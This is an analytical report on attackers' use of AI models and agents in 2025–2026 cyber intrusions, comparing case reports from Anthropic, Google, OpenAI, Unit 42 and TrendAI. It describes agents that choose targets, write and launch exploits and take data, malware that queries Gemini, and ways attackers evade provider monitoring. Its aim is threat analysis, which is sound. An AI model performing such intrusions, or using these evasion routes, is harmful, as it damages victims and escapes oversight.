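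Anthropic places this case at the most autonomous end of its range. The hacktivist's framework managed subordinate agents that did reconnaissance, reviewed code and vetted findings from different AI models. But the hacktivist also gave a good deal of direction. The hacktivist set the agents to work on an exposed search function at a campaign-management company, and they took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. With Claude's help, the hacktivist also wrote and debugged an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the widely used website software. The exploit worked on at least four sites. Anthropic did not publish how long the agents ran between instructions, so nobody outside the company can check its placement of the case.

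Much of the potential harm came from a search engine. The hacktivist combined the stolen records with tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks, including health identifiers, and published services on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement. The hacktivist made the decision to expose those people, and Claude contributed ordinary software engineering.

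| Case | Operator | Least supervised work | What people kept | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage actor | Rebuilding malware, scheduled harvesting | Each targeting decision inside networks | Over 20 organisations targeted, mail taken from at least eight |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Copying login tokens over about 34 hours | General goals, sales, ransom demands | Tokens for over 40 organisations in that job |
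| GTG-10007 | Group in Changsha, including students | Flaw research, reconnaissance, collection | Initial scope, hands-on work in networks | About 50 organisations targeted, data or access at three or more |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal actor | Finding and exploiting web flaws | Scope of the human-directed attacks | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days, main goal missed |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | Reconnaissance and code review | Targets, main tasks, publication | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

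### The decisions that people kept

Anthropic attached a caveat to its account of growing autonomy: people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, namely targets, review and money.

That list omits two approvals that people gave in the November 2025 campaign, one before each break-in and one for stolen credentials. If Anthropic's list for 2026 is complete, people in the least supervised operations now work mainly at the beginning and the end, and no longer give approvals in between. GTG-50020's pipeline fits this description, but GTG-20006 does not, because a person there still directed Claude from one target to the next.

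Operators have good reasons to hand the middle of a campaign to AI first. A failed login has almost no consequences for them, and software can often tell whether an attempt has worked. Choosing the wrong victim may bring in the police or start a diplomatic dispute, and selling stolen data means dealing with people who may cheat or inform on them. A spy agency also has to decide what it wants to know, and no result from a victim's network can settle that.

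Software also helped choose the targets, however. The reconnaissance system in Changsha expanded its own target list from round to round, and the extortionists' searches for exposed keys determined which companies they could enter. In both cases, a person set a broad category and software identified the specific targets. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that people were "heavily involved" in selection.

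Anthropic also cannot confirm that people did all the work it attributes to them. If a criminal sold data without using Claude, a person, an ordinary program or another company's model may have handled the sale. This uncertainty matters most for payment and negotiation, because they take place with buyers and victims, outside any coding agent.

### Why more autonomy need not mean more harm

Anthropic also cautions that autonomy and harm are separate. It did not list the serious compromises that a person directed at every step, but GTG-20006's work inside government networks is an obvious candidate. In one extortion case, an affiliate attacked a software company and took data from thousands of its customers, many more than in the 34-hour job. Anthropic says Claude helped the attacker understand the company's systems and build tools for bulk copying, which sounds more like advice and directed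 execution than autonomous work.

These examples do not show that close supervision makes attacks worse. An operator who gets into a ministry has good reason to supervise the attack closely, but may leave an agent alone with a hundred small websites because each has little value. The value of the victim would then explain both the supervision and the damage. A fair test would compare attacks on similar victims at different levels of autonomy, but Anthropic's cases also differ in almost every other respect.

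Anthropic argues that autonomy lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged. Suppose an attempt on a small firm has a one in ten chance of yielding $5,000, or $500 on average. A criminal who needs $2,000 worth of skilled labour for each attempt will leave the firm alone. If an agent can do the job for $100, the same attempt makes an average profit of $400, which makes this firm and every firm like it worth attacking. If Anthropic is right, most of the added harm would come from a larger number of modest attacks. The five cases are consistent with this argument but do not test it, because Anthropic gives no figures for what the operators spent or earned.

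### Google's findings on Gemini

Google's threat analysts can see how attackers use Gemini, the company's family of models. They also draw on cases from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and on malware they find elsewhere.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, reports that state-backed groups used Gemini mostly for advice. They asked it to write and fix code, research known flaws, profile people and translate messages. One unidentified group used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses, and Google soon afterwards saw the group send deceptive emails to all of those accounts. APT31, a Chinese group, went somewhat further by trying out software that connects a model to hacking tools and having Gemini analyse test results for specific American targets.

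Google concluded that no state-backed group had achieved a breakthrough capability. It found a tool being offered for building autonomous agents, but no evidence that anyone was using such capabilities in real attacks. Google was evidently describing only what it had observed itself, since Anthropic had published its espionage case three months earlier.

By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing the model as an active participant in some attacks. A suspected Chinese actor had used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents stored what they learned about the targets, switched between reconnaissance tools based on their own reasoning, and checked the flaws they found. Google judged that they needed little human oversight, but it did not report a break-in or identify the model. In the same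 edition, Google reported that a North Korean group had sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them, and that attackers' most common use of AI was still research and troubleshooting.

### Malware that consults a model

In Anthropic's five cases, the model works on the operator's side and sends commands to the victim. Some malware instead runs on the victim's device and contacts a model from there.

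Google had reported an early example, PROMPTFLUX, in 2025. It requested new code from Gemini so that it could alter itself and evade security software that recognises known files. Samples of a related program, HONESTCUE, date from September 2025. It sent Gemini a fixed request, received source code in reply and ran that code in memory to download more malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributed it to a single developer or small group, probably still working on a proof of concept. The model had little autonomy in either program, because the developer had written the request in advance and determined how the program would use the answer.

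PROMPTSPY, Android malware that the security company ESET discovered, comes closer to being an agent. It sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and a goal. The model replies with an action, such as a tap or a swipe, which the malware carries out before describing the new screen. Early reports mentioned only one use for this, keeping the malware running on the phone. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the goal was not fixed in the program's main instructions and concluded that the developers had designed the malware for a wider range of tasks.

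By the definitions used for intrusion campaigns, PROMPTSPY can operate unattended, because nobody approves each tap. But it works on one phone towards one goal, whereas the agents in Anthropic's cases handled whole stages of an attack on a company. Google named no victims in its May account and found no apps containing the malware in its official store.

Malware of this kind has an unusual weakness, since it loses access to the AI model if the AI company closes the account it uses. PROMPTSPY's developers prepared for that by letting its operators supply new access keys while it runs. The malware's requests to the model may also look harmless. Google's analysts noted that HONESTCUE's request was not malicious on its own, and an AI company with only the request to go on cannot tell that it came from an infected computer.

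### The zero-day of May 2026

In the May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group also reported what it called its first sighting of an attacker with a zero-day exploit developed with the help of AI. Several well-known criminal actors were planning to use it against many victims at once. The flaw, in a popular open-source system administration tool, let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check. Google alerted the tool's developers and may have stopped the attack before it began.

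Google did not believe the criminals had used Gemini, so it had no logs of the work. It relied on the exploit's code, which was full of textbook explanations and contained a severity score that an AI model had apparently made up. Based on these signs, Google had high confidence that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit.

The evidence that a model wrote the script is stronger than the evidence that a model found the flaw. The script's explanatory comments and invented score are typical of model-written code, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script. Google's only other evidence that a model found the flaw was the type of flaw. The developers had built in an exception that contradicted their own login rule, and language models are better than traditional scanners at noticing such contradictions.

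Even if AI did both jobs, the case fits the advice level, because the criminals were still planning the attack and Google did not indicate that an agent would have carried it out. GTG-10007's lab delegated considerably more, because its agents worked in a continuous loop from examining a product to producing working exploit code.

### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI's 2026 threat reports cover kinds of misuse other than intrusion campaigns. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, consists of case studies on scams, influence operations and a small set of accounts, probably Chinese, that sought information about Americans and drafted deceptive-looking emails. OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) in June. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covered OpenAI's August bans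 on scammers in Cambodia. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, is about Russian and Iranian propaganda. OpenAI also wrote about break-ins that year, but its own models carried them out during tests.

OpenAI had published cases closer to intrusion in October 2025. One set of accounts overlapped with a group called UTA0388. Volexity, which had no access to OpenAI's platform data, had inferred that this group was using language models. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), these accounts used ChatGPT for help with deceptive emails and scripts. Russian-speaking criminals used it to develop malware. The Washington Times (2025) quoted OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no new tactics and no sign that its models had given attackers "novel offensive capabilities". ChatGPT only gave advice in these cases. About a month later, Anthropic published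 its account of Claude breaking into companies.

### Why the three companies' accounts differ

OpenAI's 2026 threat reports describe no intrusion campaigns, but other sources report that attackers used its models in some. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes research by the security firm OpenAnalysis, which recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server an attacker had used. The attacker used both Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in real break-ins. The person behind the Mexican government breaches also used OpenAI's models alongside Claude. OpenAI may have missed operators like these, banned them without writing about it, or told only the authorities and the victims.

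Some of the difference could still be real. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the company began in 2026 to release its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. This restriction would send some attackers to other companies' models or to open-weight models, which he said were only a few months behind the best. Claude's skill at coding and agent work may have attracted attackers, as Graham suggested it did in the espionage campaign.

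The choice of cases explains more of the difference between Google's reports and Anthropic's. Google's trackers give a few sentences each to many groups and describe what most of them usually do. Anthropic wrote that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. Google's finding that most attackers ask for advice is therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding that a few leave agents to run whole stages of an intrusion.

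Picking cases for novelty also makes trends hard to judge. A company that publishes its most striking cases will produce increasingly dramatic reports as long as the most advanced operators improve, even if no one else does. Anthropic wrote that AI executed or orchestrated the majority of the operations in its September report, but the company selected those cases, and the share among all the attackers it banned could be far lower. The cases do show that such operations exist, and that a lone hacktivist and a group that included students could run them.

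The gaps in each company's view also affect individual cases. GTG-50029's agents vetted findings from several AI models, and GTG-50020's unsupervised platform reached its models through a gateway on the attacker's side, where the attacker could have switched between suppliers. In Anthropic's logs, another model's contribution can look like a person's or leave no trace, so the true level of autonomy may be higher than Anthropic reports.

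A sample of all the accounts a company has banned for cyber misuse, including the unremarkable ones, would better show how common these operations are. Anthropic has published a study of such a sample, by Guru and colleagues.

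## What 832 banned accounts show about ordinary misuse

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Attackers used most of the accounts to prepare attacks, usually by having Claude write malware, and used only 54 for lateral movement. The researchers rated 33.5 percent of accounts medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56.1 percent in the second. It is unclear how much of that rise came from a change in attackers' behavior.

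### How the researchers chose and labelled the accounts

The 832 accounts are not a random sample. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and the researchers kept only those with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK. They did not say how many they left out. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second (Anthropic, 2026), but these totals cover violations of every kind, so they cannot be used to estimate the number left out.

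The study needed accounts with enough detail to map, so it probably favoured busy ones. An account banned after a single request for a malicious script would have provided very little. The typical account in the study may therefore have done more than the typical account Anthropic bans for cyber misuse.

The researchers summarized each account's activity, picked out the techniques described in the summary and matched them to the version of ATT&CK then in use. This gave 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. Accounts averaged just under 17 observations, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques, so an observation seems to mean that an account used a technique at least once. If so, someone who used Claude to move between machines once counts the same as someone who did it a thousand times.

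The labels also do not show who carried out the technique. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the American telecoms company's annual study of security incidents, includes an earlier version of the data, with 793 accounts over 11 months. According to Verizon, a technique counted whether the user had Claude write code for it or perform it as an agent, so advice and unattended operation can produce the same label.

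Guru and colleagues also treat each account as one actor, although a group can hold several accounts, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did. An attacker who spread the work across four accounts could look like four people with narrow interests.

### How the risk score adds up

The researchers gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts.

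| Part | Points | What it grades |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical skill, efforts to avoid detection, other intelligence about the actor |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm requested, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0–30 | Ratings from Anthropic's classifiers, and investigators' view of the actual or possible consequences |

A classifier is an automated system that labels requests or conversations as likely misuse. Claude itself grades the person's technical skill from their prompts and tool use. "Vulnerability" here covers the model's side of the misuse, not flaws in the victim's software. People who reach Claude through an agentic coding tool or their own software get the most points for interface, because those routes make it easier to automate actions.

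Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, but Guru and colleagues add them. Suppose a criminal uses Claude to write working malware, and Anthropic has no evidence that anyone has deployed it. The account might get 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact. Multiplying these gives zero, but adding them gives 60, which is more useful to a company that wants to catch the criminal before there is a victim.

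The researchers acknowledge that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. An account could in principle score 70 without having harmed anyone.

### Most people used Claude before the attack

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, such as malware and other tools | 69% (574 accounts) |
| Hiding code or files from security software | 64.7% |
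| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Bypassing or disabling defences | about 55% |
| Gaining higher privileges or causing damage | 22.5% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Of the 574 accounts in the first row, 560 used Claude to write malware. The category also includes less dramatic work, such as scripts that manage large numbers of online accounts. Defence evasion, the tactic that covers the second and fourth rows, was the most common in the study and appeared in 84.4 percent of accounts.

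About 80 percent of the actors misused Claude Code, but they did not necessarily all delegate an attack to it. An agent can spend hours writing malware and testing it on the user's own computer, but a person may still carry out the attack. Such a case counts as advice under the four levels, even though the programming was highly autonomous.

Because the labels include requests for code, 6.5 percent is an upper limit on the share of these accounts that had Claude itself move through a network. The share involved in AI-directed intrusions could be higher, since an agent can break into a website and copy its database without moving to a second machine.

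Most of the help was with familiar methods. Verizon counted how many of the known malware and hacking tools on MITRE's list already used each technique that people had asked Claude about. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI's main effect was "currently operational", meaning it automated and scaled up attacks that defenders already knew how to detect. The method could not have found a completely new technique, because MITRE's ATT&CK catalog only lists known ones.

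There is also little sign that AI help had made phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get into a victim's systems, more successful against organisations. Of the ways in that people worked on with Claude, 44 percent were phishing and 32 percent were exploiting software flaws. In Verizon's breach records, which run to October 2025, phishing was the way in for 16 percent of breaches, the same as the year before. Exploiting flaws had risen to 31 percent and become the most common way in. Verizon found this overlap with the AI data concerning, but its records do not show which attackers used AI.

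### The rise in accounts rated medium risk or higher

The increase from 33.5 to 56.1 percent in the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher is too large to be chance. If each half-year had about 400 accounts, random variation would normally move the difference by only three or four percentage points. But the increase is less alarming than it sounds, because nearly all of it must have come from medium-risk accounts. In Verizon's version of the data, less than 1 percent of the 793 accounts, at most seven, were high or critical risk.

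Guru and colleagues attribute much of it to people using Claude for work inside victims' networks. They found that account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9 percent between the two half-years and automated exfiltration by 6.2 percent. Capability development fell by 12 percent and phishing by 8.6 percent. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) concludes from changes like these that attackers are applying AI "deeper in the attack life cycle".

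The full study describes the shift more cautiously, as "subtle". If the percentages are relative to the first half-year, a technique that appeared 100 times then would have appeared about 109 times in the second. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, the most common ones hardly changed, and late-stage work remained rare throughout. Such small changes in technique seem unlikely to have produced a jump of 22.6 percentage points in the risk ratings.

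Ratings may have risen partly because many accounts were already close to the boundary between low and medium, where a few extra points would move them up. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic became better at finding people who were attacking real networks, or collected more evidence about each person, ratings would rise even if attackers behaved as before. Changes to the company's classifiers could have the same effect, because their ratings feed directly into the impact part of the score.

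Newer models may also have raised the scores. The vulnerability part grades how much the model can contribute, so the same request could score more points after a better model came out. The extra risk would then be real, but it would come from Anthropic's product rather than a change in the attackers. A move to Claude Code is a less likely explanation, even though using it adds interface points. People who used only the chat interface, only a coding tool or only their own software had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles.

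Half-year averages for each of the three parts of the score would help separate these explanations. A rise mainly in impact would fit the researchers' account better than a rise mainly in vulnerability, although the classifiers would still complicate the interpretation.

### Skill and number of techniques are weak guides

In this study, attackers' skill and the number of techniques they used were only weakly related to risk, though security teams often judge attackers by both. The correlation between skill and the rest of the risk score was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. (The researchers removed skill from the score first to avoid partly comparing it with itself.) The correlation between the number of techniques and the score was 0.27. Squaring these figures shows that each factor accounts for only 7 or 8 percent of the variation in risk.

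Skill made little difference to how many techniques people used. The least skilled averaged about 16 and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic's explanation is that the model now supplies technical knowledge that an attacker used to need.

That is plausible, but the correlations may be too low for other reasons. Claude judged skill from what people typed, and an expert who leaves an agent to work alone may type very little. Selection can also lower the correlations. If Anthropic tended to notice people who were either highly skilled or doing something obviously dangerous, the unskilled people in the sample would be unusually dangerous, and skill would look less important than it is among attackers in general.

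Lateral movement was a better guide, and no other technique predicted the score as well. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of this difference may come from how the score is calculated, because it depends partly on ratings by classifiers and investigators, and a request for help inside a compromised network is likely to get a high rating.

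### Why counting techniques misses autonomy

GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. That is nearly twice the median, but dozens of medium-risk actors had similar profiles, and several low-risk actors used more than 30.

A list of techniques leaves out their order, how quickly one followed another and who chose the next. One person might ask Claude for 30 pieces of code over several months and never run most of them. Another might give an agent the same 30 techniques and let it work through a company's network overnight. Both would have 30 entries in the data. Guru and colleagues therefore argue that GTG-1002 stood out because its scaffolding let Claude link the stages of an attack together. They add that a person still directed the final download of stolen data to the attackers' machine.

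The score does not measure autonomy directly. Its only clear link to autonomy is the points it gives for interface, and most of the accounts used Claude Code, as GTG-1002 did. A state-sponsored group with clear intent, skilled operators and victims in government would probably have scored close to 100 even if a person had directed every command. The claim that scaffolding made GTG-1002 exceptional rests on the investigators' knowledge of the case, and the study has no measure of scaffolding to test that claim across the other accounts.

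ATT&CK has started to record attackers' use of AI. According to SCYTHE, a security software company, the version released in April 2026 added techniques such as "Query Public AI Services". Guru and colleagues want MITRE to also add categories that span the existing tactics and describe how an agent chains techniques together or selects targets by itself. Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

### The typical account and the headline cases

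A typical account in the study belonged to someone who used Claude Code to write malware, tried to hide it from security software and did not ask for help with lateral movement. This profile is a composite of separate majorities, but it is very different from the operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which the company did not present as typical.

The 54 serious cases in a year still amount to about one a week, from a single company and only among the accounts with enough detail to study. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. If so, the study would understate what the most capable attackers do. The study also ends in March 2026, and several operations in the September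 report continued or began after that.

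## What researchers found on attackers' own servers

The study of 832 banned accounts did not measure scaffolding, because scaffolding runs on the attacker's machines and an AI company sees only the requests it receives. Researchers can sometimes read the scaffolding directly when an attacker leaves a server open to the internet, and several such finds became public in 2026. The most widely reported is exploit_agent, a system that Google described on 16 November and that much of the press called the first fully automated AI cyberattack.

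### What a server's contents can prove

An attacker's server may hold the attack software, the operator's standing instructions, lists of targets, logs of what the agents did, and stolen data. The code is the best evidence of which decisions the operator delegated. If it launches a finished exploit without an approval step, the operator has delegated the decision to launch. The best evidence of what happened is in the logs, which record each command, the target's reply, and often the model's stated reasons.

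Files found on the same server are hard to connect to one another. A disk may hold both a program that can break into websites and a database stolen from a website, even though the operator stole the database by hand months earlier. Attackers also download tools they never run. Only a log can connect the program to the theft, and careful attackers delete logs or turn off logging. Even a complete log doesn't show whether somebody was watching the screen, ready to stop the program.

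The sample may also be skewed. The Palo Alto Networks research team Unit 42 could read one attacker's files only because the attacker's agent had started a file-sharing program in the wrong folder and published the whole workspace. If agents make such mistakes more often than people do, exposed servers will over-represent operators who delegate a lot to them. The published analyses also cover very few machines, whereas The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that about 1,000 suspected attack servers have been found since October, most of them hosting tools such as ARTEX, an open-source AI system for penetration testing.

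### What exploit_agent automated

When a software maker fixes a flaw, it publishes new code. Anyone who compares the new code with the old can see what changed and often work out what was wrong, and every site that has not installed the fix is still vulnerable. exploit_agent made this comparison continuously for popular web applications. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that exploit_agent's agents then looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it.

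The flaws were therefore n-days, which are much easier to find than unknown flaws because the patch narrows the search to the lines that changed. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that, for roughly this reason, Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on n-days than on zero-days.

The framework could use several frontier models through outside AI companies and other models that ran locally, where no AI company can see the requests. An AI company with some of this work in its logs might have seen a request to explain a code change, an everyday programming task, but not the attack that followed.

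Google found the framework on a staging server, a machine that attackers use to store tools and stolen material. The server also held data from victims and scripts for exploring a network, guessing passwords and installing web shells, which are hidden pages that let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script removed web shells left by rival attackers. Information about the victims suggested the operator was mainly interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education.

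Comments in the configuration file were in Russian. One labelled the access keys for the AI models as being for an "exploit_agent pilot", so Google may have found an early trial. Another was an instruction to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". This reads like a coding assistant's message to its user, so an AI model may also have written part of the framework. Google did not name a group or government.

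### What "without a human in the loop" covers

Google claimed that attackers had fully automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". A human is in the loop if the system waits for a person's decision before acting. Taken literally, the claim covers two steps, finding a flaw and using it to break in.

Press accounts made stronger claims about autonomy. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack run "end-to-end" by AI, with no human involved "at any stage of the intrusion". Google encouraged this reading with a statement that the era of such attacks "has arrived", quoted in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026).

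| Stage | What Google found | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which software to watch | Continuous comparison of popular web applications | Probably a person, during set-up |
| Choosing victims | A concentration of French sites in three sectors | Unclear |
| Finding the flaw, writing the exploit, launching it | An automatic sequence with no approval | exploit_agent |
| Exploring the network and keeping access | Separate scripts on the same server | Unclear |
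| Taking and using data | Victims' data on the same server | Unclear |

Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that this was the first example Google had identified of an attacker using language models to automate finding a flaw, writing the code and exploiting it "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". She did not extend the claim to what the attacker did after getting in. The article describes the other scripts as "capable of" further criminal activity, but does not make clear whether exploit_agent started them, a person did, or they were never run.

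The choice of victims is harder to interpret. Popular web applications run all over the world, so a system that attacked every unpatched site it could find should have hit many countries and industries. The victims were instead concentrated in French media, entertainment and education, which suggests that a person supplied a list or a filter. Alternatively, the applications the system watched may happen to be popular with French publishers and schools.

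It is also unclear how well the system worked. Google did not disclose how many organisations the attacker breached with it, according to Matthews. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that Google had found a system "set up to" go from a published fix to "an attempted break-in", which leaves open whether any attempt succeeded.

AI-written exploits often fail. After the maintainers of PHP, a language that many websites run on, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. Nobody has said that exploit_agent produced any of these exploits, but its drafts probably failed often too. If the operator isn't watching, a failed exploit just uses a little computing time and sends some conspicuous traffic to the target's server. Google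 says that attack frameworks of this general kind "trade stealth for velocity".

exploit_agent was therefore designed for unattended operation from the patch to the attempted break-in. In the November 2025 espionage campaign, a person had to approve exploitation, so the operator of exploit_agent gave up a decision that a state-sponsored group had kept. The stolen data does not show that the automated part succeeded, because the attacker could have taken it with the ordinary scripts on the same server. That possibility is a serious one, because on the server that Unit 42 examined, the stolen data did come from attacks that a person carried out.

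### The operator in Zhuhai

Unit 42 published its findings on 30 July 2026. The operator was a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai who used the names knaithe and KnYuan. The operator gave orders over Telegram to an agent built with Hermes Agent, an open-source framework, and running on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. Andy Piazza, a research director at Unit 42, said in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* that his team could read the configuration files and the instructions passed to the models.

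In one recovered session, from 7 May, an agent chose its own targets. It started with a known flaw in a program for building AI applications, downloaded a published exploit, and found 84 installations. One ran a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the attack. The agent judged the product a poor target and looked for a better one. It compared how widely ten product families were used, weighed the published exploits by severity and popularity, and chose a workflow-automation program with about 25,000 installations exposed in China.

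It sampled about 100 of these, checked the versions of roughly 40 and found three that were vulnerable. It then reread the exploit's code and determined that the attack needed a form open to the public, but the forms it had found required a login. It tried more than 50 other systems without success before the recovered log ends.

Unit 42 recovered no human instruction after the initial task. The agent dropped a failing approach, picked another product to attack and narrowed its list of targets, all decisions that people made or supervised in many other campaigns. But its judgement was mediocre. It chose the second product largely because the exploit was popular and the flaw was severe, and it checked the attack's main requirement only after it had searched for victims.

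The operator also attacked systems by hand, and these attacks worked better. They produced all three confirmed data thefts and let the operator run commands on 11 other systems. The operator spent several days attacking a government body in Malaysia, refining the attack and returning through a proxy to hide its origin.

Across manual and autonomous work, the operator tried to exploit more than 460 targets. The three confirmed thefts give a success rate of about 0.7 percent, or about 3 percent if the 11 systems are included. The agent had no confirmed successes, so neither rate measures its performance. The operator's true rate could be higher, because Unit 42 saw signs of a batch attack on an unknown number of systems whose list the operator had deleted. Piazza played down even the confirmed thefts, describing them as "some basic data" taken from the edge of a couple of organisations' networks.

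This is a poor comparison of people and agents, because the operator and the agent attacked different products through different flaws. The operator also spent days on one victim, while the agent's recorded session ended after two failed ideas. But it does show that finding an autonomous agent and stolen data on the same server is not evidence that the agent stole the data.

Unit 42 went further, writing that the workflow confirmed a "functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability" and that the agent had failed by a narrow margin, since targets with weaker settings would have been open to it. The first claim is too strong because the agent never got into a target and so could not show what it would do inside one. The second depends on how common the weaker settings are, and the agent found none in the systems it checked. Unit 42 also credited the agent with doing "hundreds of hours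 of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". That estimate seems high for looking up ten groups of products, reading some public code and checking a few dozen addresses, much of which a person with ordinary scanning software could do in a day or two.

The server's files were incomplete too. The operator had also set up OpenAI's Codex and given it access to the exploit-development folders, but no record of its conversations survived on the server. OpenAI later filled part of the gap, telling Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

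### Three servers aimed at Japan

TrendAI, the business-security arm of the Japanese company Trend Micro, examined three exposed servers that attackers had used against Japanese organisations. Trend Micro published the findings in *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not Only ARTEX") on 23 October 2026, after a series of data leaks that many people in Japan had blamed on AI. The report classifies the three cases as AI-driven, AI-assisted and limited AI assistance.

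The AI-driven case used CyberStrikeAI, another open-source penetration-testing tool, which attackers had earlier used against Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), the platform divided the work among 44 agents. Its workflow covered reconnaissance, exploitation, exfiltration and a written report, and the platform could produce fake login pages in Japanese.

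During a short period in October, at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan, underwent what TrendAI calls "validation activity", which means checking whether a suspected weakness is real. Each organisation had a report in the same format with an index of evidence, and TrendAI took this uniformity as a sign that the platform produced the reports routinely. The reports are good evidence that the agents ran, but weaker evidence of successful intrusions, because a penetration-testing tool reports a confirmed weakness whether or not anyone goes on to steal anything.

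In the AI-assisted case, a person led the attack for 24 days in August and September, using a language model to speed up planning and build tools. The operator got into a digital map server that still had its default password, and took land-ownership and commercial records, Windows passwords and email. The operator also looked for AI services to hijack, apparently to get cheap computing power.

In the third case, AI only helped write tools and scripts for an experienced operator, who ran at least six campaigns between January and October against VPN devices and other equipment at the edge of company networks. This case and the map-server case both fit the advice level, while the CyberStrikeAI platform was built to carry out whole stages by itself. The list of what it automated doesn't make clear whether a person approved any of those stages.

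TrendAI has not established which AI models the attackers used, and it found nothing to suggest that the three cases shared an operator. It said that in all three, the attackers got in through old, exposed systems and careless settings, and that their work still consists of looking for such weaknesses.

The theft that The Hacker News describes in most detail came from the AI-assisted case. This resembles what Unit 42 found, and timing may partly explain both. The CyberStrikeAI activity was only weeks old when TrendAI published, whereas the human-led attack had already ended. Victims often discover thefts much later, so a recent operation will tend to have fewer confirmed thefts.

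### The breaches in Mexico

The Mexican government breaches point the other way, because the attacks whose files Gambit Security recovered had succeeded.

TrendAI has tracked what is probably the same operation under the name SHADOW-AETHER-040. It began in late 2025 and used Claude through a command-line tool against Mexican government bodies, according to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev. A second campaign, which TrendAI attributes to Portuguese speakers, used similar tools against Brazilian financial organisations from April 2026. The summary describes both as "full-cycle" intrusions in which agents wrote new attack scripts as they went, which makes detection harder.

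As recorded, a person ran the Mexico campaign and Claude did much of the technical work. "Full-cycle" and Dragos's phrase "primary technical executor" describe which tasks the model performed, but not how often the attacker stepped in or which decisions the attacker kept. The case could therefore be directed execution or supervised operation. Calculating a success rate would require a count of the organisations the attacker tried and failed to enter.

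In the Mexico case, an attacker used a capable model for weeks and got into a national government's systems. This arrangement gets less attention than full autonomy. The agent in Zhuhai, by contrast, ran alone on one general task. The Mexico case rules out a conclusion that the Zhuhai and Japanese servers might suggest, that agents fail at real intrusions and people have to finish the job.

### Which autonomous attack came first

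By the end of November 2026, several organisations had published something that could count as the first autonomous AI attack.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | TrendAI | One agent independently ran reconnaissance and lateral movement inside a target's network |
| 30 July | Unit 42 | An agent chose targets and launched attacks without human intervention, but did not get in |
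| 8 September | Google | No fully autonomous attack pipeline seen in use against real targets |
| 10 September | Anthropic | Some operations ran for hours or days with minimal human input |
| 16 November | Google | Discovery and exploitation of flaws with no human in the loop, for the first time |

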